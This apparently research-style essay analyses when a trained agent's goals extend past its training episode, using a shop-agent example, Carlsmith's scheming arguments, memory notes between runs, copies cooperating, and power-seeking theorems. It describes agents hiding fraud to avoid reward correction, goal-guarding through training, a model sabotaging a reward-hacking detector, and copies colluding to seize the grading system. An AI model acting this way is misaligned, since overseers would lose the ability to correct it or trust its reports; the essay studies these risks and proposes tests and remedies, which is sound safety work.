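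Corrêa and colleagues prove that training on selected answers is a special case of REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for every answer kept and 0 for every answer thrown out. The selection acts as the reward function, so nobody has to write one. In their experiment, the checker judged each plan on its own merits, so no plan was rewarded for helping a later generation of the model. The improvement in planning therefore doesn't show whether a model would make a sacrifice to help a later one.

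Outside the laboratory, people select among a model's outputs, and they may do so long after the episode ends. They keep code that still works and share answers that turned out well. If a developer collects that material six months later to train the next model, six months of consequences will have affected which behaviour training strengthens, even if the original conversation lasted only five minutes.

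### Rewards that change after Friday

The shop's owner may learn in March that some of January's sales were fake, and might then lower the January reward and train the agent on the corrected figure. Carlsmith warns that if developers can go back and change an episode's reward, the incentivized episode may extend without limit. Any later event that could lead to a correction can then affect the weights, and so can anything the agent does to prevent the correction. An agent that cares about its final January score would have a reason to keep the fraud hidden in March, or to gain control of the records a year later.

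Leaving the January reward alone also has a drawback, because training then rewards any fraud that isn't caught by Friday. A third option is to improve the Friday checks and apply them only to new episodes. The same trick would then earn future agents less reward, while the January agent's reward would not depend on whether anyone discovers it later. This approach is slower than correcting the old reward, and the developer has to accept that training has already strengthened some bad behaviour.

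Developers will also want late rewards because they teach planning. Suppose a trial order from a new supplier costs an extra $50 that week and has an even chance of saving $20 a week afterward. An agent rewarded on Friday learns to avoid trial orders. If the reward comes ten weeks later, the savings average $100, so the agent learns to place them. With enough examples, it can also learn which suppliers are worth trying, which a grader could only guess on Friday. But the more a late reward teaches the agent to plan ahead, the more it weakens the episode boundary.

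One possible compromise is a fixed settlement date. If the owner waits 30 days for returned purchases and then makes the reward final, the incentivized episode lasts about five weeks, but it still ends. It would also overlap with the next few episodes, so the first week's agent would benefit if later agents handled its returns well. That gives it a reason to influence them, perhaps through notes.

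### Checks for week-long episodes

A developer who wants the boundary to fall on Friday would have to look at the whole training process, including decisions that nobody thinks of as training:

- **Credit:** Follow one action from Monday through the training code and list every reward that affects how training treats it. The sum should stop on Friday, with no estimate of later reward added at the cut-off.
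- **Grading:** Set a date after which nobody can change the reward, and include the wait for that date in the length of the episode.
- **Selection:** Record how the team chooses between versions of the agent and between training settings. If it compares them by results after several weeks, it is selecting over those weeks. It could instead score each version on separate weeks that all start from the same saved state of the shop.
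- **Data:** Find out who selected the agent's past work for retraining, when they did so, and what they already knew about its results.

The developer could then run the take-or-give test with the same training code, in a simulated shop where a week passes in minutes. In some runs, sacrifices this week would benefit the same agent next week, and in others they would benefit nobody. If the agent makes more sacrifices when they benefit it the next week, something in the training process is rewarding it across the episode boundary.

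A pass is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have discovered that giving helps. Krueger and colleagues made their tests extremely simple for this reason. A developer could also start some runs with an agent that already gives and see whether training removes the habit, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the agent that blocked the camera. One run isn't enough, because if a third of runs led to giving, as in the Q-learning experiment, five runs would all pass about 13% of the time, and ten runs about 2%.

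## Whether the trained model's goals stop at the boundary

A developer could pass all of these checks, so that nothing after Friday evening affects the shop agent's weights, and the agent could still have the goal of high sales next month. Training changes the agent's goals only through its behaviour, and a goal that extends past Friday can lead to the same behaviour until then as a goal that stops there.

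In Carlsmith's gold-coin example, a model that wants coins within ten minutes earns the same reward as one that wants them over all time. The two goals lead to different choices only when the model can give up coins now for more tomorrow. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected people for caring about the next trillion years, though some people do care about them.

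*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines an agent's "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals that fit its training rewards. The paper proves that if the agent learns some goal from this set, it will probably avoid being shut down in one kind of new situation. For the shop agent, the set might include "high sales by Friday", "high sales this year" and "high sales forever", and the rewards don't determine which of these it learns.

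The large number of possible far-reaching goals tells us little about whether a model will have one unless we also know how likely training is to produce each goal, and nobody has shown that training is about equally likely to produce them all. Carlsmith gives a loose version of this counting argument some weight when he estimates the risk of scheming. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the argument altogether. Arguments that give a reason why training would favour one kind of goal are better.

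### Goals without deadlines

Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting goals to extend past the episode is that goals don't usually come with time limits. If a developer trains a model to solve maths problems in five minutes, the model may learn to want the problem solved, and it needn't stop wanting this when the five minutes are up. A deadline makes a goal more complex, so if training favours simpler goals, it may leave the deadline out.

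A simpler goal would probably save very few parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion parameters that uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A simpler goal wouldn't save even that much, because the model needs such concepts to do its work, whatever its goal. Extra parameters are needed only to link a concept to the model's motives. If the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

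Carlsmith made this rough estimate for goals that lead to scheming, but it seems to apply to deadlines too, since the shop agent already has to know when Friday is. Training might favor the simpler of two otherwise equal goals, but simplicity is unlikely to outweigh even a small difference in reward.

A goal can also stop at the boundary without including a deadline. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what the answer leads to. A shop agent that only wanted to answer each email accurately would have no reason to prepare for next month. The simplicity argument is more worrying for goals about the amount of something in the world, such as money or sales, because more time always allows more of it.

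### Discounts and clocks

An agent trained with a discount factor may also apply it to rewards that come after the episode ends. Suppose γ is 0.9 per day, and on Friday the shop agent can give up 1 point to gain 10 points on Monday. With a strict boundary, Monday's points are worth nothing. If the agent keeps discounting at the same rate, they are worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, so it accepts. During the week, training teaches the agent that a reward one day later is worth a little less. The drop to zero after Friday is a strange exception, because the shop's customers and stock are still there on Monday.

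Further training might correct this. How far ahead the agent cares presumably depends on some of its weights, and training could adjust them until it ignored the following week. But training does this only if caring about next week reduces the agent's reward this week. If the agent never has to choose between reward this week and what it wants for next week, training will do little to change those weights.

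The agent may also measure time differently from its developers. Carlsmith distinguishes calendar time from "model time", which a model might measure in simulated steps, words or mouse clicks. Suppose the shop agent trains in a simulator where each week allows 500 actions, and learns to care about sales within 500 actions. If suppliers reply slowly in the real shop, 500 actions might take three weeks, and the same goal would then extend two weeks past Friday. Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about how a model measures time makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal that stops at the boundary has to stop at a particular moment in calendar time.

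A model may at first have a jumble of habits and impulses rather than a well-defined goal, and settle on a long-term goal only when it tries to work out what it really wants. Some people have adopted very long-term goals after reflecting on ethics, but Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about AI. Many thoughtful people still choose short-term goals, and a model whose impulses all concern the current episode might do the same.

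### One run or many

An agent that wants reward also needs some idea of whose reward counts. Unlike an on-episode reward seeker, a "beyond-episode reward seeker" wants reward for a larger self, such as every run that uses the same weights. For the shop agent, that larger self would include next week's run and the copies working in other shops.

A language model may have this larger idea of itself before it starts reinforcement learning. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and much of the text about AI models treats each one as a single character with one name. Developers may then use character training to give every copy the same stable personality. Anthropic, for example, aims to give its Claude models a stable sense of identity through a written constitution. A model that began to seek reward after this training might naturally take "my reward" to mean reward for every copy.

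There is only weak evidence that a model's goals extend to other runs. In one experiment, researchers asked a model to write instructions for a system that would detect reward hacking, and the model quietly made the instructions less effective. The system would not have checked the model's work in that episode, so the sabotage could help only other runs. But the researchers had deliberately trained this model to hack its rewards. On the other hand, Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single run. A model's idea of itself may be easy to shift toward either a single run or many.

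### What a sacrifice costs

The main argument on the other side is that training penalises sacrifices for the future, such as the billing agent's documentation. Carlsmith imagines the maths model spending its five minutes on a passionate letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. Even if the letter improved the chances of a solution, the model would get no reward for it, and training would make such letters less likely.

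Developers can create these choices on purpose. They could repeatedly offer the coin-collecting model more coins after the episode if it gives up coins now, and train it to refuse. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method before a model has "situational awareness", meaning it understands that it is in training and how training works. Once it does, it might refuse the offer only to protect its long-term goal. Developers also have to think of enough kinds of offer, since a model that learns to refuse coins might still accept computing power.

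Ordinary work can penalise beyond-episode goals too, if episodes affect one another. Suppose developers train a model to report honestly, in a separate episode, whether it cheated in the one before. An on-episode reward seeker admits the cheating to earn reward now. A beyond-episode reward seeker may hide it so that the developers don't fix the flaw that made cheating possible. This protects its future rewards but lowers its score on the report. Similarly, when several copies of a model work on the same software and developers grade each on its own part, a copy that stops to help another loses reward.

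When training episodes are isolated, an agent rarely has to choose between reward in the current episode and benefits in later ones. An agent that seeks reward beyond the episode could therefore get through training unchanged, without hiding its goals. Isolation helps keep training from rewarding anything after the boundary, but it also removes the chance to penalise an agent for caring about what comes after. One solution would be to let the agent make sacrifices for later episodes, as in the take-or-give test, while making sure that training never gives it credit for the later benefits.

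### Unnecessary reasoning

Even if a far-reaching goal never leads to a sacrifice, reasoning about it takes computation. Carlsmith considers a schemer that must work out, each time it acts, that doing well in training will help it later. If this takes 10 steps of reasoning and the network can do at most 10,000 steps in a row, the schemer uses at least 0.1% of them on reasoning that an on-episode reward seeker can skip. That fraction is a thousand times the one millionth of its parameters that a simpler goal might save.

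The two percentages measure different resources, so the comparison is only suggestive. A model with memory could also reach the conclusion once and store it. Carlsmith warns that both effects may be too small to matter, because training has "slack", meaning it doesn't remove every small inefficiency. Stopping training a little earlier could make more difference than either. He thinks the disadvantage of extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but he doesn't consider either argument very strong.

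Checking for opportunities to escape or secretly sabotaging safety research would take far more reasoning than deciding to do well in training. So this argument is stronger against an agent that is actively scheming than against one that hopes next month's sales will be good.

### How a model could protect a wider goal

A penalty doesn't always remove the goal that led to it. When a beyond-episode reward seeker loses reward by covering for another copy, training might narrow its goal to the current episode. The agent might instead start goal-guarding, which means keeping its goal but not acting on it until training is over. To do this, it has to understand how training would change it, plan around that change and avoid mistakes.

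Reward seekers may find goal-guarding, or keeping training from changing their goals, harder than other schemers do. An agent that wants to fill the world with paperclips knows it can't do so during training, so it loses little by waiting. A beyond-episode reward seeker constantly gets small chances to help other copies of itself, and each one it takes may lead training to change its goal. The change may also be small, since the agent already wants reward and only has to stop caring about reward in other runs. But reward seekers pay close attention to how developers grade them, which helps with goal-guarding.

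Training might even create a long-term goal because that goal leads to goal-guarding. Carlsmith imagines a model whose goal is to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, which distracts it from the task. Training could replace the curiosity with a better goal. But it could also raise the model's reward by extending the curiosity far into the future, because the model might then do the task well for now in order to pursue its curiosity later.

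Carlsmith doubts that training can easily make this change, because it adjusts weights in very small steps and each step has to improve the reward. Caring about the next hour instead of the next ten minutes wouldn't give the model a reason to scheme if it had no hope of escaping within the hour. He compares the change to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain. But he doesn't rule it out, since training often finds routes that people wouldn't expect.

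Developers' choice of which models to keep can also favour a protected goal. An on-episode reward seeker doesn't hide its faults from later inspections, so developers are more likely to find them and reject the model. Redwood Research points out that a capable agent with a long-term goal would try to gain influence once deployed, because influence helps it achieve the goal. If developers keep the models that look best in tests, they may keep the one that is better at hiding its faults.

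One researcher's tentative estimates from 2026 weigh these arguments for reward-seeking models in the near future:

| What the model wants | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode only | 55% |
| Reward beyond the episode, without goal-guarding | 20% |
| Reward beyond the episode, with goal-guarding | 25% |

These numbers are personal judgements, and they apply only if the model seeks reward. The 55% rests on three expectations: that near-future models will be poor at goal-guarding, that their idea of themselves will be easy to change, and that their training episodes will affect one another to some extent. If developers keep episodes isolated, the third expectation will be wrong. Even as they stand, the estimates give a 45% chance that a reward seeker's goals extend past the boundary, which is far too high for a developer to assume they stop there.

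In 2023, Carlsmith put the chance at about 25% that a model would do well in training largely to gain power later. His estimate is for somewhat better-than-human models that pursue goals coherently, understand their situation and were trained on long, varied, real-world tasks. It covers every long-term goal that could lead to scheming, not only reward, so it can't be compared directly with the estimate above.

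### What a longer episode changes

Carlsmith suspects, for several reasons, that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals more likely. The most concrete reason is that a model's goal may not be a separate part that training can simply replace. To become a schemer, the model may also need the habit of planning ahead, an interest in distant events and accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions. Month-long episodes would already teach it many of these, so training would have less left to change.

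He also suggests, more speculatively, that a model trained on long episodes would think more about what happens after they end, and might come to care about some of it. He has a vague intuition, which he admits he can't justify, that a model used to caring about a whole month is more likely to drop the limit than one used to caring about five minutes. Simplicity doesn't justify it either, because "a month" is not obviously a simpler or more complicated limit than "five minutes".

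The first reason is weaker if models already understand the distant future from short tasks. In *The scale problem in AI*, an online discussion, one participant argues that even a model working over short periods would benefit from understanding why buildings exist, which involves understanding families and their plans for decades ahead. Another replies that short episodes teach a model little about things that hardly change during them. Both could be right about different models. A language model has read about mortgages and careers before its first episode, so a month of running a shop may teach it less about the future than it would teach an agent that started with no knowledge. The language model would still get more practice at acting for the sake of later results.

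Longer episodes may also give training fewer chances to teach the boundary. Suppose each episode offers the agent one chance to give up reward now for more reward in the next episode. In 90 days of training, an agent would get 12 such choices with week-long episodes and 2,160 with hour-long ones. Developers could make up for this by offering several choices in each episode. The difference comes from the amount of training data, so it doesn't show that a week-long horizon is inherently harder to learn than an hour-long one.

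### An experiment that could tell

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the length of training episodes and then measured how far ahead the model's goals extend. The closest work measures success at tasks. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim et al., 2026) found that increasing task length alone made training very unstable, because the models had trouble finding good actions and working out which ones had helped. Models trained with shorter horizons did better on longer versions of the tasks. A skill learned over a short horizon can therefore carry over to a longer one, but whether concern for the future does too is a separate question.

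Tests for reward-seeking don't show whether a model's goals stop at the episode boundary either. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by researchers who developed one such test, says the strongest reason to expect reward seekers to resist correction is that a model might please its overseers now to achieve something else later. Such a model and an on-episode reward seeker both seek reward, so researchers also have to test why a model seeks it.

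Carlsmith proposes training models on episodes of different lengths and seeing how far ahead they care, using models that don't yet know they are in training. With the shop agent, researchers could start from one model and train separate versions on simulated episodes of an hour, a day, a week and a month. All versions would get the same amount of training, and none could affect a later episode. The researchers would then offer each version a series of trades, such as giving up 1 point now for 3 points after some delay, and find the smallest later gain it would accept.

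| What the agent has learned to want | Gain later in this episode | Gain in its next episode | Gain for another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode only | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Its own later reward, discounted | Accepts if large enough | Accepts if large enough | Refuses |
| Reward for every copy | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

If the hour-long version refused gains just after its boundary but the month-long version accepted them, this would support Carlsmith's suspicion that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals more likely. If every version refused them, a long episode would look much safer. As in the take-or-give test, the researchers would need several training runs for each episode length.

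An agent might also refuse because it doesn't understand or believe the offer. The researchers could ask it to predict the later gain, and check that it accepts the same trade when the gain arrives before the episode ends. To find out whether it tracks elapsed time or the number of actions, they could run the simulated shop at different speeds while keeping the number of actions the same. They could then train some versions to refuse trades across the boundary and give them a different job, such as working on the billing system, to see whether they still refuse.

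The results would be hardest to apply to the most capable models. A model that knows it is in training and wants to protect a long-term goal would refuse every trade across the boundary, just as an on-episode reward seeker would. Researchers would then need other evidence, such as signs of the goal in the network's internal workings.

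## How memory and parallel copies weaken the boundary in use

Suppose training has worked and the shop agent cares about nothing after Friday evening. In training, a simulator reset the shop before each new week, so nothing the agent did could affect the next one. In deployment, a new run starts on Monday in the same shop, reads notes about last week, and may share files with copies that run other shops. The notes and shared files are cross-episode channels, meaning they let actions in one episode affect another. Through them, an agent can come to act for the sake of later weeks, even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

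### How agents carry information between runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with an empty context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that people write, and notes that Claude writes for itself, such as notes on a user's preferences. Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes, according to Anthropic.

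Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature, which is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the software turns a conversation into memory files for later conversations once it has been idle for a while. Anthropic also lets several agents share one store of memories. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a process in which software reviews past sessions and rewrites the store, with or without a person approving the changes.

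Agents also carry information forward within a single job. When the context window fills, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) warns that the summary can omit a detail the agent still needs. The summary crosses an episode boundary only if the same conversation continues into another job. But OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends keeping one long conversation for work that people expect to revisit, and such a conversation could cover dozens of episodes.

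| What carries over | Who writes it | Does it reach another episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a conversation | The surrounding software | Only if one conversation covers several jobs |
| Standing instructions | People | Yes, but people choose the contents |
| Memory files | The agent or a background process | Yes |
| Shared code and documents | Agents and people | Yes, including copies working at the same time |

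An agent that cares only about this week has no reason of its own to write notes for next week, just as the billing agent had no reason to write documentation. Developers can still get notes by rewarding the agent for writing them or by having a background process write them. Even perfect episode-level myopia therefore doesn't prevent notes from carrying information between episodes.

### The length the agent believes in

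The training code determined which rewards shaped the agent's weights. Once the agent is at work, that code may not be running, and the agent's behavior depends on when it thinks its reward will come. Suppose the agent is instructed to make the shop a success this year, and its notes are headed "Week 14". It could reasonably conclude that the whole year is one episode, since one reward can cover many conversations. It would then have a reason to hide money in April for use in September, even if every episode in training lasted a week.

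There may also be no reward after deployment. Redwood Research thinks some models will act as if they were still in training, since a model that made less effort whenever it wrongly thought training was over would have earned less reward. Such an agent would look for the training episode that best matches its situation, and might assume its current episode lasts a week if all its training episodes did. A different model might care less about reward as it became surer that nobody was training it. Its other motives would then matter more, and the episode boundary would not limit them.

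Developers may want to keep training agents on real work, and could score each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment. An agent that believed its episode lasted that long would then be correct. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that a model might treat the deployment as its current episode and cooperate across all its actions. It would then care about outcomes after Friday, until the deployment ended.

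### How notes can change an agent's aims

The shop's owner wants the agent's notes to carry facts, such as which supplier delivers late, but the notes can also pass on aims. In March, the agent might write "keep the wholesaler happy" because a discount depends on it. If the discount has ended by June, later runs may still treat the wholesaler's happiness as a goal in itself.

An agent's aims can shift even within one context window. Arike (2025) found that language-model agents sometimes drift from their instructions as interactions accumulate and users urge competing objectives on them. The test didn't involve notes passed between episodes, so it shows only that instructions can become less effective during long work.

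Redwood Research is most worried about drift that starts with a single run, which might happen if a task is unusually ambitious or if the agent reflects on what it wants and reaches a strange conclusion. A run that wants the shop to dominate its industry by 2030 has a reason to recruit later runs and can do so through the notes, while one that wants a good score on Friday has no reason to pass that wish on. Over many weeks, long-term aims could therefore take up a growing share of the notes, even if few runs arrived at them independently.

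Whether an aim spreads depends on how many later runs adopt it. Suppose 50 runs read a note, and one in 20 adopts its aim and writes a similar note for 50 more. Each note leads to 2.5 others on average, so the aim spreads. If one reader in 100 adopts it, the average is 0.5, and the aim dies out. Nobody has measured these rates for long-term aims in real agents.

Pre-deployment tests could miss this kind of drift because the agent might not yet have a long-term aim to hide. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such drift could therefore occur in less capable models than scheming that begins in training. As evidence that odd traits can spread, it cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. But that persona was conspicuous, and a hidden long-term plan would have to go undetected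 under much closer scrutiny.

There may be less drift than expected, because notes that help with this week's work could crowd out notes about distant plans, and a well-trained model might ignore a strange suggestion from an earlier run. But a shift from wanting reward this week to wanting reward every week would be harder to notice, because the two aims usually lead to the same behaviour.

Anthropic considered such spread in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos. It judged the risk low largely because the model wasn't good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out unnoticed. Redwood Research mostly agrees about current models, but expects this argument to stop holding soon as models improve.

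### Why one-episode copies might cooperate

Copies could also work together without any change in their aims. Suppose ten copies of the shop agent could seize the system that grades them and give every copy 100 points. Each copy that helps raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points but loses 5 points on average from the risk of detection. If all ten help, each can expect to gain 40 points and lose 5. But a single copy's help adds only 4 points to its own expected score, so it does better to leave the risk to the others. This is the free-rider problem, and if every copy reasons this way, the plan fails.

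Copies that run at different times also have trouble rewarding each other. A copy might create a hidden login in week one that another copy uses to seize the grading system in week six. The first copy gains only if the second goes back and raises the first copy's score, and by then the second already has what it wants. The first copy is like the driver in Parfit's thought experiment, who won't help a hitchhiker who will have no reason to pay later. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that a hitchhiker dies in the desert if they follow causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it will cause.

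Returning the favor would be much easier for the copy that controls the grading system than for the hitchhiker, since the copy only has to change a number. As with cooperation between single actions, caring slightly about the earlier copy could therefore be enough to make it do so. The week-one copy might foresee this and take the risk.

The free-rider problem also weakens if the winning copy can repay others at little loss to itself, because it could reward only those that helped. If the other nine copies help, the tenth now gets nothing by holding back, but it can give up 5 points to join them and get a 40% chance of 100. Redwood Research notes that the winner might misjudge who contributed, which would leave some temptation to free-ride.

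A copy with a long-term aim could exploit this by promising reward to many copies that care only about their own episodes. Redwood Research thinks those copies would probably believe the promise if a takeover looked feasible, because keeping it would require so few resources. They would then be working towards an aim they didn't share.

### Training copies not to help one another

Training could remove this cooperation by rewarding interacting episodes separately. Suppose one copy earns 20 points by cheating on a coding test, and a second copy, in a separate "confession" episode, can then earn 5 points by honestly reporting whether the first one cheated. If the second copy covered up the cheating, it would miss out on the 5 points and get none of the 20, so the model learns to report the cheating.

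An experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, suggests that such lessons can spread beyond the training task. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, the model played a game against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced answers that beat the group's average.

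If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and scores (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and scores 16/15, or about 1.07. Training strengthens defection because the defecting answers score above the group's average of 0.5, even though a group that always cooperated would average 1 and one that always defected would average 0.

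Training changed Kimi's stated views as well as its moves in the game. After 70 training steps, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. It also agreed 18 times that cooperating with a copy was irrational, up from none in 20 attempts before training.

This method would not change copies that already cooperate reliably, because if all 16 answers cooperate, every score equals the average and training pushes in neither direction. The researchers also made the game simple so that the effect would be easy to see. They expect the pressure to be weaker and noisier in realistic work, and say that other training might override it. Two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also start from a view that favours cooperation in this game. Each preferred functional decision theory in 100 answers out of 100. But a model's stated preference for a decision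 theory may not predict how it acts when its own reward is at stake.

Confession training works only if developers can tell an honest confession from a false one, and it doesn't show what a copy would do if offered a share in a takeover. Developers could also undo its effect by rewarding all the copies on a project for the project's overall success, which would make them part of one episode.

### What the remedies cost

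Deleting the agent's notes every Friday would close the most direct channel, but the agent would have to relearn the shop every Monday. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the retailer Rakuten reports that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97% and their costs by 27%. Harvey, which builds AI for legal work, reports that "dreaming" raised its agents' completion rates about sixfold. These figures are customer reports published by the company that sells the feature, and they may not apply to other work. They still suggest that some businesses would lose a lot by clearing memory.

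Clearing the notes also leaves the shop's emails, code and stock records in place, and a copy could put a message in any of them. Copies may find channels that nobody intended, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did when they exchanged messages during their July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

A less drastic option is to let the agent read notes but not write them, which both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems allow. Someone else then has to decide what to record. Redwood Research suggests making later rewards harder to deliver by deleting the records of runs in which one copy monitors another. Nobody who seized the training system could then reward those exact runs. Developers would lose little, because they can run the monitor again on the same material when they need training examples.

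Limiting notes to facts keeps more of what the agent has learned. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* recommends storing verified facts in project files, which makes them easier to check. But "the Friday grader never opens the returns ledger" is a fact, and it would help next week's run cheat. A strict facts-only rule would also remove the reasons behind decisions, along with any unwanted aims. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* advises recording the reason for an important decision so that later readers can judge whether it still applies.

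A person could review the notes instead. The 25 kilobytes that Claude Code loads are roughly 4,000 words, which the owner of one shop could read every week. A memory store that hundreds of agents share would need AI reviewers, and Redwood Research warns that text or code might pass on a tendency without looking suspicious.

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent when its episode ends. The owner could say that the agent's reward becomes final at six o'clock on Friday and that nothing later will change it. This corrects the agent's mistaken belief about the episode's length only if the agent trusts the statement. Redwood Research recommends always describing rewards honestly in a part of the instructions that models learn to trust. It doubts that developers could lie for long, because agents that learn from shared experience would probably find out.

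An exact endpoint has its own drawback, because the agent can time its behaviour to it, as the one-legged robot did. The shop agent might cancel Saturday's deliveries on Friday afternoon to improve the week's accounts. The owner could give each copy a smaller job with an earlier endpoint, but copies with narrow jobs would collaborate less well, like departments in a large bureaucracy. The statement also has to be true, so the developer couldn't train the agent on the shop's results from the following months.

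## When seeking power pays within a single episode

Suppose the shop agent cares only about Friday's reward, knows when the week ends and passes nothing on to later runs. On Monday morning, it still has most of the week ahead, and more money, wider access or extra computing power could raise that reward. Whether these are worth pursuing depends on how long they take to get, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how much of the week would be left to use them.

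### Why power helps with almost any task

A larger budget would let the shop agent advertise more, the billing agent rent a faster server, and a research agent buy better equipment. Access to more files and accounts saves time on most jobs. Extra computing power lets an agent try several approaches at once. Control of the scorer lets an agent get a high score on any scored job without improving the work.

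An agent can get some of these things properly, for example by asking the owner for a larger advertising budget. The danger is that an agent will take them without permission and stop people from taking them back. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an agent that is given the job of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole planet into computers to work on the proof.

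Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked when an agent that maximises reward would do this sort of thing. They define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the maximum total discounted reward an agent with a given goal could collect from position s onwards. R(s) is the reward for already being at s, which the agent can't change. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step, so a position doesn't count as powerful just because the future is long.

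Suppose an agent stands before two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where the agent stays forever. The right door leads to a hallway, from which the agent can enter any one of three rooms and stay there. The hallway and each of the four rooms has its own reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The left room has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

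Going right gives the agent more power, but it isn't always the better choice. If the agent goes left, it receives a reward of L at every step. If it goes right, it receives J once, in the hallway, and then M, the highest reward among the three rooms, at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, going right is worth (1 − γ)J + γM per step. Since L is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that going right is better equals the average of that expression, which is 1/2 + γ/4. If the agent instead adds up its rewards without discounting and stops after H steps, the chance is 3/4 − 1/(4H).

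| Discount factor | Episode length with the same effect | Chance that going right is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 72.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 74.75% |

With a discount factor of zero, the agent compares only the hallway and the left room, so the three rooms beyond the hallway make no difference. Those extra options become more valuable as the agent gives more weight to the future.

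Turner and colleagues prove their main theorem for a discount factor of 1, where the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. If an assignment of rewards makes the left room the best of the four, swapping its reward with that of a room on the right makes going right better. Every assignment that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, so going left can't be better in a majority of cases. The same argument works whenever one choice leads to more places to end up than another. Avoiding shutdown counts as seeking power in this sense, because a machine that is off has only one place to end up.

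Some of their results hold at every discount factor, but these require a stricter symmetry, in which the options on one side include an exact copy of the options on the other, with the same timing. The two doors don't meet this condition because the three rooms are one step further away than the left room. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of anyone else in the environment.

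### What the theorems leave open

The theorems describe optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The shop agent can't see what its customers are thinking, and no training method would make its policy optimal. But Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extended the results to many other decision procedures, if changing a setting can point them at different goals. It also showed that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead to power-seeking.

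The theorems' claims about most reward functions also have the same weakness as the counting argument about goals. They give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but developers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Gaining power can make most goals harder to achieve. Power is an average across goals, so a position can have a lot of it by being enormously useful for a few goals and slightly inconvenient for all the others.

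The largest gap is between an optimal policy and a trained model. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, which is a reason to be cautious about applying his theorems to them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* narrows the gap, but its proof assumes that the agent learns a goal that fits its training rewards and acts on it.

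Philosophers disagree about how much truth there is in the idea that agents with many different goals would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the power-seeking theorems don't establish the very strong claim that the case for existential risk needs: that a wide variety of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that the theorems rest on specific assumptions about the agent's goals and situation. But it argues that the idea contains an important truth, and shows that several kinds of power are useful, to different degrees, for a wide range of goals.

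Part of this dispute doesn't apply to an on-episode reward seeker, because we know its goal and don't have to ask what most goals would lead an agent to do. The remaining question is whether taking power would raise its reward before the episode ends, which we can roughly quantify.

### How long is too long?

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent can earn 1 point an hour by honest work, or it can spend s hours trying to seize resources, earning nothing in the meantime. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. For the rest of the episode, the agent earns 3 points an hour if the attempt succeeded and nothing if it failed.

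In an episode of H hours, honest work earns H points. The attempt earns an average of 0.5 × 3 × (H − s), or 1.5(H − s). It pays when

1.5(H − s) > H, which means H > 3s

If seizing the resources takes 20 hours, the attempt benefits the agent only in episodes longer than 60 hours. The agent would therefore have a reason to try it in a week-long episode but not in a day-long one. If a faster agent can seize them in 5 hours, the threshold drops to 15 hours, and the attempt becomes worthwhile even in a day-long episode.

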